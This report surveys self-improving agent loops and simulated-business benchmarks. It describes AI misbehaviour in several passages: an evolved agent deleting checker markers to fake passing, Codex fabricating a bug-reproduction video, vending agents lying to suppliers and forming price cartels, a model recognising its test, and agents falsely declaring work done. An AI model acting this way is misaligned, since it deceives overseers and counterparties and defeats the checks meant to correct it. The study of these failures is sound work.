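| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

A harness that one model wrote made a newer model far more useful, which matters to a company whose provider keeps replacing the model. The finished harness carried over, but the table doesn't show whether the evolved agent would also find the next improvement more easily on unfamiliar work.

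The gains lasted longer than in the comparison runs but showed no sign of growing. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run. Their best agent roughly matched the best hand-designed open-source agent but performed worse than the best commercial ones.

These results are now dated, partly because SWE-bench Verified is no longer considered a reliable benchmark. An audit that OpenAI released in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). It also found that, of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

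This weakens comparisons between models more than it weakens the two experiments, because each experiment started and ended with the same model, so anything the model had memorised was there from the beginning. A better harness might still help a model use a memorised answer. Zhang and colleagues chose Polyglot partly because models were less likely to have trained on it, so the gain on Polyglot is more reliable.

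### Autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent edits a small model's training code, made this kind of loop more widely known. In March 2026, Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, reported that autoresearch had run 37 experiments on one of his models and improved it by 19%.

That is a useful result for a loop that needs so little attention, but it is weak evidence of compounding. The total gain could have come from 37 experiments that each added about half a percent, or from two lucky finds and 35 failures. The agent itself also doesn't improve. It is the same at the 37th experiment as at the first, except that it has a longer record to read. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar setup, in which the original agent wrote all the changes, and the gains soon tapered off.

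### Systems that edit how they improve

Later systems have tried to improve the search itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (July 2026) describes two of them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a version by both its own score and its descendants' performance, because a mediocre agent can still produce good descendants. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a task instead of in a separate round of self-modification.

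The most ambitious successor is the system in *Hyperagents*, from March 2026, which two of the researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine worked on. They had noticed that their earlier design was limited by a fixed piece of code, written by people, that determined how each agent improved itself. The design also relied on the task and the self-modification needing the same skill. That is true when the task is programming, but an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't become better at rewriting its code as a result.

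A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including the meta agent itself. Researchers still set the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which versions of the program to modify next.

In programming, this freedom brought no visible advantage. After 80 iterations, the hyperagents scored 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, up from 8.4%, a gain comparable to that of the older system. The difference appeared elsewhere. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Another was to write the reward that teaches a simulated four-legged robot to move. After 100 iterations, the median scores on tasks that the loop had never used were:

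| System | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the original meta agent throughout | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine as designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The improvement in paper review looks larger than it is because the first agent scored zero. That agent failed because it didn't give its answer in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning to use that format. The hyperagents' lead over the version that people had adapted by hand is not statistically significant, but matching that version without the manual work is still an achievement.

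The researchers then tested whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements. They froze meta agents from the finished runs and gave each one 50 attempts to build a better agent for a new task, which was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original meta agent had a median gain of 0.0, while those from the finished runs gained 0.620, even when they started from the original task agent. During the earlier runs, they had added a record of which changes had worked and a memory for plans and lessons. In one memory entry, the system wrote that its last change had made it accept 94% of papers and that it planned to use stricter criteria.

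This is the clearest sign so far of an agent that got better at improving agents, and the skill carried over to a different subject. But it did not speed up later improvement for long. After 200 iterations on mathematics grading with self-modification switched on, the experienced hyperagents reached 0.640 and the inexperienced ones 0.610, a difference that is not significant. The experienced ones had already reached 0.630 in the 50-attempt test with their meta agents frozen, so another 150 iterations with self-modification added about 0.01.

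With experience, the agents seem to have reached roughly the same level sooner. A human-designed grader still scored higher than both, at 0.670. When the loop started from that grader, it raised the score to 0.700, and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark. *Hyperagents* states that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The model and the tasks were both fixed, and either could have limited the improvement.

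### What happens when nobody picks the winner

In all these experiments, a separate program tests every version, and in most of them it also decides which one to build on. This gives the agent a great deal of help, and *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) removed most of it.

In CodeClash, two models each write a program that plays a game, such as poker or a tank battle, against the other's program. In every round, each model has up to 30 turns to edit its code, and nobody tells it what to change. The programs then compete, and the system copies the match logs into both models' folders. From earlier rounds, the models retain only what they wrote in those folders. Yang and colleagues tested eight models in six games, with ten tournaments of 15 rounds for each pair in each game, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds.

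The models won less often after a loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest, won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. For o3, the figures were 65% and 26%. After five losses in a row, Sonnet 4.5 won less than 15% of the time, and every other model won less than 10%.

These figures overstate the failure to adapt. A model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent, so its chances would look worse after a loss even if neither side changed its code. Win rates between two models also can't show whether both are improving, because one side's win is the other's loss. Some models, including Sonnet 4.5, did better against their opponents as a tournament went on, while GPT-5 did worse.

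Programs written by people are a more stable benchmark because they don't change. Yang and colleagues ranked 58 of them for one game and 264 for another by strength, and had models work their way up each ladder, playing seven rounds against each opponent. No model reached the top of either ladder. A model had to win the last round against an opponent to advance, and most runs ended because it failed to do so rather than because it lost most of the rounds. Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against one expert's program.

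The working habits behind these results matter more for a business than the scores do. Models made up reasons for their losses, changed code without checking whether the change helped, and filled their folders with redundant files. Giving them more information did not reliably help. When Yang and colleagues let three models read their opponents' code in one game, Sonnet 4.5 read it in 99.3% of rounds and did slightly worse than before, while GPT-5 read it in only 12.8% and did better.

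The models in CodeClash date from 2025, and newer ones probably test their changes more often. But the results are still worth comparing with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which also got stuck when it had to build on its latest version, good or bad. An agent that writes mediocre changes can make progress if a reliable check rejects the bad ones. CodeClash left that checking to the agents, which mostly didn't do it.

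### Loops left alone for a week

Dan Luu (2026) is enthusiastic about loops of agents and runs them for days at a time, but in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* he describes the same weakness from daily use. Luu is a programmer who spent the first decade of his career at a chip company with unusually thorough testing.

His loops become less productive over time. When he leaves one alone for a few days or a week, it usually still does some useful work, but much less than if he had checked it every day. Agents tend to add unnecessary complexity, and anything the tests don't cover gets worse as changes accumulate. He has tried to replace himself with a panel of reviewers, each a model playing a well-known engineer or a contrarian. One objected to needless complexity, and another insisted on measuring before building. With the panel, he still had to step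 in, but less often.

Luu's most detailed example is a program that plays Azul, a board game about collecting coloured tiles. It should be an easy case for a loop, because every game ends with a clear result. He knew nothing about writing such programs when he began. He used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and let the agents choose what to try. He says that, in hindsight, every direction they suggested was bad.

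The program learned by playing against itself. Luu found that testing new versions against old ones, the obvious way to measure progress, can be very misleading. A series of changes can easily produce a version that beats all its predecessors and seems to have gained 1,000 or 2,000 Elo points, but is no better against people or against programs with a different style. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a player rated 1,000 points above an opponent should score about 99.7% against them.

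A program can beat all its ancestors without getting better at the game, because they all play in similar ways. If they all neglect one kind of threat, a new version can win by exploiting that neglect, and the next can win by exploiting whatever that version neglects. Luu also saw the program's training error fall with no change in its results against real opponents. No stronger program was available to test it against.

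He corrected the project by plotting many measures, looking for anything odd and searching for its cause. For example, at one stage the program almost always opened in the second column of the board. It had learned that this column is best on average, so it kept choosing it and rarely learned what the others were worth. Adding randomness to its practice games did not help, and lowering the value it placed on that column would only have hidden the symptom.

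Luu solved this by copying some practice games partway through and swapping the columns. A nearly full second column might become a nearly full fourth column, and the program learned that finishing the fourth was just as good. From there it learned that a half-full fourth column was worth extending, and eventually that it could open there. Its play became more robust throughout the game.

Other people have built Azul programs without this step. One developer saw their program make a terrible move and had Claude write a series of fixes. The program stopped making that move but kept making other bad moves caused by the same fault.

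Luu thought his program played Azul better than people do after he had spent about five hours on it. After about 20 hours, it was far stronger than any other Azul program he knew of. The reigning world champion said it seemed the stronger player, though he hadn't tested it thoroughly. Agents wrote the program, but Luu, who had no background in the field, supplied the judgement that made it good.

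Luu repeated the experiment with later models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 failed in the same way and suggested many of the same bad ideas. Claude Fable, which Anthropic released in 2026, also failed this way at first, but after 15 to 20 corrections it could, unlike the other two, work effectively in an autonomous loop.

This is one man's experience with one game, and by then he knew which mistakes to look for. Even so, it is evidence for both sides. Fable needed a person who could recognise a wrong direction, so it did not run unattended. But if the corrections are now few enough to count, their number may keep falling. An owner would also want to know whether the corrections carry over to the next project or someone has to make them again.

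### Progress that is only noise

A loop can also report steady progress when nothing has changed. In one of Luu's tests, GPT-5.5 had to make a piece of code run faster. The speedup, where 1.0 means no change, varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.075. That is larger than the 0.069 gap between the best and worst average speedups among all the GPT settings he tried.

Suppose a loop drafts 20 new versions of an agent's instructions, none of them any better or worse than the old ones. It runs each version once and keeps the best. If the noise follows the usual bell curve, the highest of 20 results lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

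1.87 × 0.075 ≈ 0.14

The loop therefore records a 14% improvement. If it does this for five rounds and multiplies the gains, its log will show compounding gains and an agent nearly twice as good as the original (1.14⁵ ≈ 1.93), even though the agent's ability has not changed.

Repeated runs reduce the illusion, because the noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of runs. They also cost money. Luu's runs of this task cost about $24 each:

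| Runs per version | False gain of the best of 20 | Cost of one round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | $480 |
| 4 | 0.07 | $1,900 |
| 25 | 0.03 | $12,100 |
| 100 | 0.01 | $48,400 |

A cheaper method is to run all 20 versions once, pick the winner, and compare only the winner with the old version in new runs. With 25 new runs of each, the comparison costs about $1,200 and has a standard error of about 0.02. The comparison must exclude the winner's first result, because the winner was selected partly by luck.

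Real harness changes go wrong in the same way. Luu's colleagues recommended "caveman mode", an add-on that makes a model answer in very short sentences to save money. It seemed to cut costs by about 70% after two runs, but the saving was about 26% after 50 runs. The results seemed slightly better on that task, but were probably worse on two others. A loop that tested the change twice on a single task would have adopted it and recorded the wrong reason.

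Repeating a test doesn't correct for an agent's adaptation to the particular tasks in it. That requires held-out tasks, which play no part in choosing which versions of the agent to keep. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose by 24 points, from 14% to 38%, on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided its search, but by only 16.5 points on the full benchmark, which consists mostly of other tasks. The starting agent had scored about the same on both sets, so the gap is probably due to luck or adaptation to those 50 tasks rather than differences in difficulty. It amounts to about a third of the 24-point gain.

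For paper review and mathematics grading, *Hyperagents* uses three separate sets. The agent learns from the first, the system chooses parents by their scores on the second, and the researchers use the third only at the end. The third set has to stay out of the loop because a loop that is scored on it every night will slowly adapt to it too. In Luu's case, the equivalent would be a set of Azul opponents with different styles that the program never trains against.

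### Scores that the agent has hacked

Reward hacking is harder to detect than noise because a hacked score comes out just as high when someone repeats the test. Salesforce cited one such case against the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Zhang and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes faked tool use when its context grew very long. It wrote a command and a made-up result as ordinary text, then reported that all the tests had passed. They ran the system on this problem for 150 iterations. To detect fakes, they made the harness add special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If those markers appeared in text the model had written, the checker counted it as a faked tool call.

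Version 96 legitimately reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the markers from the harness, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the checker flagged nothing and the model could still invent results.

A loop that kept only the highest-scoring version would have chosen version 114 and built on it. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checker's code from the agent, and they report that hacking was more frequent when they left it visible. Hiding the code evidently isn't enough if the agent can still change the data the checker reads. The archive stores every change to the code, which made it possible to see exactly what the agent had done.

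An agent can fool a human evaluator too. In mid-2025, Luu asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug in a program. After several wrong answers, it named a plausible change and said it had confirmed the answer with a test. Luu asked for a video, and the agent produced a convincing one in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. When Luu tried the feature by hand, he discovered that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the bug.

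Held-out tasks stop an agent from learning the answers, but as *Hyperagents* acknowledges, they don't stop it from gaming the score it trains on. A check is more robust if the agent can't access it at all. Luu says he has not managed to build a loop that improves software quality without outside feedback, from a person or from the software's actual use. At his company, he set up agents that turn customers' support requests into proposed fixes and new tests. Customers supply the evidence that something is wrong, and a person reviews every fix before it goes in.

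## Can an agent manage a simulated business for a year?

Feedback on business decisions is slow and mistakes cost money, so researchers also test agents on simulated companies. An agent runs a company, usually for a simulated year, and is scored mainly on how much money it has at the end.

### A vending machine in software

The best-known of these tests is *Vending-Bench 2* from Andon Labs, whose chief executive expects agents to run some large companies within a few years. The agent starts the year with $500 and a simulated vending machine on a street in San Francisco. The location costs $2 a day, so an agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay that fee for more than ten days in a row.

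The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, bargains with them by email and places orders. The goods arrive at a storage room, and the agent moves them into the machine. The simulator calculates sales from the price, weather, season and day of the week. Card payments reach the account within a day, but the agent has to collect cash from the machine.

Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to cheat, and even the honest ones try to get as much as they can. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, so each run is slightly different. One simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent has tools for notes and reminders to help it keep track.

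The score is the bank balance on the last day, normally averaged over five runs. Unsold stock does not count toward the score, and the agent's instructions state this.

The original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) found that results varied widely from run to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or digressed into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. The paper found no clear link between these failures and when the model's context window (the limited amount of text it can take in at once) filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

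### Scores since late 2025

The record on Vending-Bench 2 has tripled in about a year:

| Date | Model with the top score | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |

The last figure comes from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The new leader may be ahead by luck, because its lead of about $970 over GPT-6 Astra is smaller than the ±$1,074 that Andon Labs gives for Astra's score.

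The straight line that Andon Labs fitted to the record scores in September rises by $822 a month. This is the fixed-gain pattern from the worked example of compounding, although equal dollar gains in a simulator may not mean equal gains in ability. More importantly, each record came from a provider's new model, not from an agent improving itself.

Epoch AI compares the scores with about $63,000, Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn. The estimate does not come from a person running the machine for a year. Gemini 4 Carbon reached 26% of that amount. At $822 a month, it would need nearly five more years to reach $63,000.

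Newer models do not always do better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than its predecessor, Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged only $5,422. The comparison used six runs per model.

One possible reason is that models have begun to recognise the test. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified its environment as a simulation and recalled details from the paper about how the simulator sets demand. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and a customer's complaint as a possible exam question. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more than others for the same goods. It came twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the poor result, since the model also bargained weakly and had trouble remembering things. Still, because the model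 treated its customers as possibly simulated, its score is a poor guide to how it would treat real ones.

### How the high scorers earned their money

Andon Labs reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year, that they are good at getting low prices by bargaining hard or finding better suppliers, and that some of them lie.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows it made the number up. By this standard, Opus 5.5 lied repeatedly. In one run it was paying $1.35 for a can of soda and told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused. The competitor matched the invented price. In another run it multiplied the actual prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices.

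GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, also lied to suppliers. It kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes and refused most refunds. But GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of these models and, according to Andon Labs, never lied, so a high score doesn't require deception. It's unclear how much deception adds to a given model's score, because measuring that would require comparing runs in which the model can lie with runs in which it can't.

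Price agreements occur only in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. They didn't affect the scores in the table above, because those agents ran alone. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, later denied it, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals who had run short.

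Later models differed in this respect:

- Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start a price agreement in its Arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.
- Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.
- Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, though it went on lying to suppliers.

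Cheating doesn't guarantee a win in the Arena either. TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol came first in the July round with about $7,400 and Opus 5 came second with about $7,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 the highest balance, at $11,182, but that score is from a solo run. GPT-5.6 Sol had suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

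The instructions help explain this conduct because they make the final balance the only measure of success. An owner who wants honest dealing has to ask for it and check. A self-improvement loop that selected for profit could well keep the version of Opus 5.5 that is best at inventing quotes.

### Harder companies

Three tests from the summer of 2026 give agents more to manage. In June, *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) put agents in charge of a fictional software company for 500 days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent writes programs that query its databases, set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large clients. It can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations and social media posts. Competitors keep raising what customers expect.

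Sixteen models had three runs each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run above the starting balance. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs, both around day 190. A program with fixed rules and no language model made $15.8 million. It kept prices constant, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to match recent use.

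Two of the three successful companies were no longer going concerns by the end. Opus 4.8 lost all its customers partway through its best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol wound its customer base down to zero by day 420. The score counts only cash, so an agent can do well by building up a company and then running it down for cash. Fable 5 still had customers in the final week, which is closer to what an owner would want.

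*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) compared agents with people. The agent runs an online store that orders each item from a supplier after a customer has bought it, so it holds no stock. It starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, and can list up to 50 products at a time from a catalogue of 98,843 taken from the Chinese wholesale site 1688. Twice a simulated day, it can search for products, change prices and look into orders. It pays suppliers immediately but receives customers' payments after delivery, and refunds or bad reviews may follow.

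Shi and colleagues ran eight models in two harnesses, three times each, for a total of 48 year-long runs. The simpler harness, ReAct, gives the model little more than the store's tools, while Hermes adds code execution, planning, memory and skill files. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, ended with an average of 59,460 yuan. Three people with no experience of online selling averaged 217,610 yuan, so the best agent's average was 27.3% of theirs.

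The people won by handling almost five times as many orders as the best agent, though they kept only about 35% of their sales as profit, against the agent's 47%. They also stayed more active, making over 8,000 tool calls each, compared with about 1,400 for that agent. Three people are a small sample, and they used a dashboard instead of the agents' interface. But the gap is large, and beginners are a modest standard for a business. Ten of the 16 combinations of model and harness beat a program that followed simple rules, such as replacing products that hadn't sold for a week.

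*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, August 2026) tested 18 models, with five runs each. An agent starts with 100,000 yuan and runs up to four online stores, choosing among 576 suppliers, about a quarter of which are frauds. GPT-5.6 Sol ended with an average of 1,431,425 yuan, about 14 times the starting amount. Fable 5 was second with 805,000. Most of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and their entry, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, came fifth.

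| Test | Length | Starting money | Best agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-BENCH | 500 days | $1 million | $12.6 million (best of three runs) | $15.8 million (fixed rules) |
| MerchantBench | 365 days | 3,000 yuan, including deposit | 59,460 yuan (average) | 217,610 yuan (three beginners) |
| E-Commerce Bench | 365 days | 100,000 yuan | 1,431,425 yuan (average) | none |

E-Commerce Bench has no human or rule-based result to compare with the fourteenfold gain. A simulator's designers decide how easy it is to make money, so comparing multiples across tests is not very informative.

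A high average can also include bankruptcies. GPT-5.5 came third in E-Commerce Bench with an average of 702,000 yuan, but it went bankrupt in two of its five runs. Both times it had spent its money by day 17, before any revenue arrived. That risk is probably too high for someone with only one shop, though an investor with five could accept it.

### How long runs go wrong

Several current models can evidently keep up a routine for a simulated year, so length alone isn't what makes agents fail. In *StoreBench* (October 2026), seven models operated a store for 365 simulated days, with up to twelve operations a day and no scripted crises. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-Max, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored between 0.966 and 0.976, near the top of the scale and well above a reference strategy's 0.764.

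Some bankruptcies look like what the sceptics' arithmetic suggested, with one uncorrected mistake among thousands of steps ruining a run. The more common problem is a bad habit that the agent never drops, and *MerchantBench* lists four of these.

**Inactivity.** Qwen3.7-Max in ReAct acted in 68% of its working sessions in the first quarter of the year, but in only 23% in the last. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the store could not recover, although it still had useful options, and did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 sessions. Gemini 3.8 Flash also waited instead of acting in four of nine StoreBench attempts, claiming that a background process was running the store. It scored an average of about 0.1 in those attempts and 0.799 in the other five. One GPT-5.6 Sol run declared the store complete halfway through the year and stopped.

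**Narrowing the control loop.** An agent can keep a store running while doing less and less to manage it. It reacts to suppliers' price changes and delays but no longer looks for new products, adjusts prices or asks why sales are falling. In ReAct, Qwen3.7-Max made fewer tool calls over time, and the share spent checking on suppliers rose from 14% to 34%. A person who looked only at the activity log could easily miss the neglect.

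**Agents can ignore delayed feedback.** A product can sell well for a week before the refunds start. The agent then has to connect the refunds with an earlier decision and remove the product. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 did this in the runs that Shi and colleagues examined, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro left its listings unchanged after refunds. The human participants also searched for a safer product that the same customers would want.

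Fraud in E-Commerce Bench has a similar effect. Most of the money lost to fraud goes to suppliers that deliver defective goods or too few of them, which the agent discovers only after paying. Of the 1,141 deals that agents made with fraudulent suppliers, 943 were for a product that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice. No message names the supplier responsible for a bad batch, and agents mostly didn't trace the batch back themselves.

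**Agents stored false beliefs in memory.** In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the others. In this simulator each product has its own demand, so removing one gains nothing. The belief stayed in the agent's memory, and the store's range shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Qwen3.7-Max wrongly noted on day 282 that the year would end on day 285. It stopped filling empty places in the store with 83 days left, and noticed the mistake only after day 285 had passed.

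A false note is harder to catch in a simulated business than in programming. Opus 4.8 could have tested its belief by removing five products and checking whether the rest sold more, but any change in sales might also have come from the season.

### Whether the agents learn

A rising balance doesn't show that an agent is learning. A shop that earns 20,000 yuan can buy more stock, sell more and earn more again, even if its manager gets no better at making decisions. To detect learning, a test has to compare the quality of similar decisions made early and late in the year.

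Fan and colleagues did this with 8,647 repeat purchases of the same product from the same honest supplier. An agent that learns how far a supplier will go should pay less over time, or at least no more than its own best price so far. An agent that pays 8 yuan, then 9, then 10 overpays on both repeat orders, while one that pays the same prices in reverse order never overpays. For each model, they divided the actual overpayment by what it would have been if the same prices had come in random order. A ratio below 1 means that the agent's prices tended to improve, and one above 1 that they tended to get worse.

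The median was 1.369. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview (0.834) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.918) were below 1, and of these two, only the Qwen model's result is unlikely to be due to chance. Fifteen of the 18 models were clearly worse than random order. Results on other measures were similar. Sixteen models won less from bargaining in the second half of the year than in the first, and 17 completed a larger share of their negotiations with fraudulent suppliers late in the year than early.

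The harness may be one cause. When an agent's context reaches 120,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the harness deletes the oldest part, including any prices in it. The agent can save up to 20 notes that survive these deletions, but only 2.1% of tool calls used them. The model's weights don't change during the year, so the agent can learn only from its own records. Fan and colleagues can't tell how much each factor contributes. A harness that automatically saved every price and showed it before the next negotiation might remove much of the problem.

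MerchantBench offers some evidence that learning helps. Hermes, which lets an agent turn its experience into skill files, raised final assets by 53.3% on average over ReAct. Agents wrote 18 skills in 17 of the 24 Hermes runs and later used all but one of the skills. GPT-5.6 Sol revised its store-management skill 7 to 15 times per run, and its average result was 29% higher in Hermes than in ReAct.

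But Hermes also provides code execution and better planning, so the gain can't all be due to the skills. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote no skills and still did 11.5% better in Hermes, while Kimi K2.6 wrote one in every run and did slightly worse. Some skill files contained careful rules with supporting evidence, while others were mostly disorganized notes. Even in Hermes, most of the models became less active as the year went on, which is hard to reconcile with compounding improvement.

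In *CEO-BENCH*, Fable 5 kept revising its plans late into its best run and wrote programs that forecast customer losses and cash for the final weeks. This adaptation probably contributed to its high score, but the test doesn't measure whether the later revisions were better than the earlier ones.

None of the tests measures improvement from one run to the next. The researchers treat the three or five runs of a model as independent repetitions, so an agent that goes bankrupt in one run starts the next with no memory of it. This works for comparing models, but it leaves out the kind of learning a self-improving company depends on.

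The rule-based program in *CEO-BENCH* suggests how much such learning might help. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu tried many settings for its rules in the simulator and report the best. The program therefore benefited from repeated attempts, while each agent had to learn the market during its only attempt. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the agents, but it also means that a plain search over past runs was enough to beat all of them.

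A direct test would be easy to set up. One agent could run the store for ten simulated years, keeping its notes and skills from year to year, while a second agent with the same model started each year without any. New products and suppliers each year would prevent the first agent from relying on memorized answers. If the first agent learned, it would outperform the second, and if its learning compounded, its lead would grow by more each year.

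### What a simulator controls and what it leaves out

A simulator can give every model the same market. In E-Commerce Bench, fixed rules determine what customers buy and which offers suppliers accept, and a language model only puts the suppliers' decisions into words. Any difference between two agents' results therefore comes from what the agents did. Real shops can't be compared this way because no two have the same street, season and competitors. A simulated bankruptcy also hurts nobody, so researchers can let 90 companies run to the end and count the agents' mistakes.

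Vending-Bench 2 is less controlled because a language model plays its suppliers. *CEO-BENCH* criticises this design because these suppliers can reward an agent for promises that no real business would believe. That may be why the invented soda price worked, but real suppliers may also match quotes they can't check.

The harness can matter as much as the model. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, both commercial programs for coding agents. The agents took far fewer steps per simulated day and earned less than they did in a simple harness built for the test. The researchers suspect that the programs' instructions focus too much on software engineering. A poor result can therefore come from the wrong harness, which the owner or the agent itself could change.

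The simulators also make business easier. The agent is given a business, an open account and a written goal. It files no tax returns, and it can raise its score by forming a cartel that would be illegal in most countries. It also doesn't pay to run its own model. Andon Labs puts that cost for a year of Vending-Bench 2 at $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, which gets 93% of Astra's score. A vending machine that earns about $15,000 can afford either model, but in a business with thin margins the cost could determine which one to use.

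Customers in these tests follow a formula, even if it is a complicated one, so they can't talk an agent into a discount face to face, invent a new use for a product or start a campaign against the shop. Goods don't get stuck in the machine, and the simulation ends after a year, before any long-term effects of the agent's reputation can appear. Researchers have to test agents outside the simulator to study these things. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave an agent a real office shop to run, and Make Me a Million-Bench uses real money.

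## Shops and companies run by agents with people around them

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad where customers paid. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, reordered stock and dealt with customers on Slack, an office messaging program. It could search the web. It could also keep notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model's context window.

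Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment. The customers and the goods were real, but the agent never had to bargain with an outside supplier.

### A shop that gave things away

According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent was good at finding unusual products but bad at making money from them. One customer offered $100 for six cans of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had it for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a while it told people to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

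The shop lost money overall, and the steepest loss came from tungsten cubes. An employee had asked for one of these heavy metal blocks as a joke, and others then asked for them too. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then sold them for less than it had paid.

The agent also didn't reliably learn from its mistakes. When an employee asked why it gave staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers, it called this an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

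On 31 March, the agent made up a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When an employee told it that no Sarah worked there, it threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. The agent then described in its notes a meeting that never took place, in which security explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke, and it returned to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this or why it stopped, so an owner could not count on a similar recovery.

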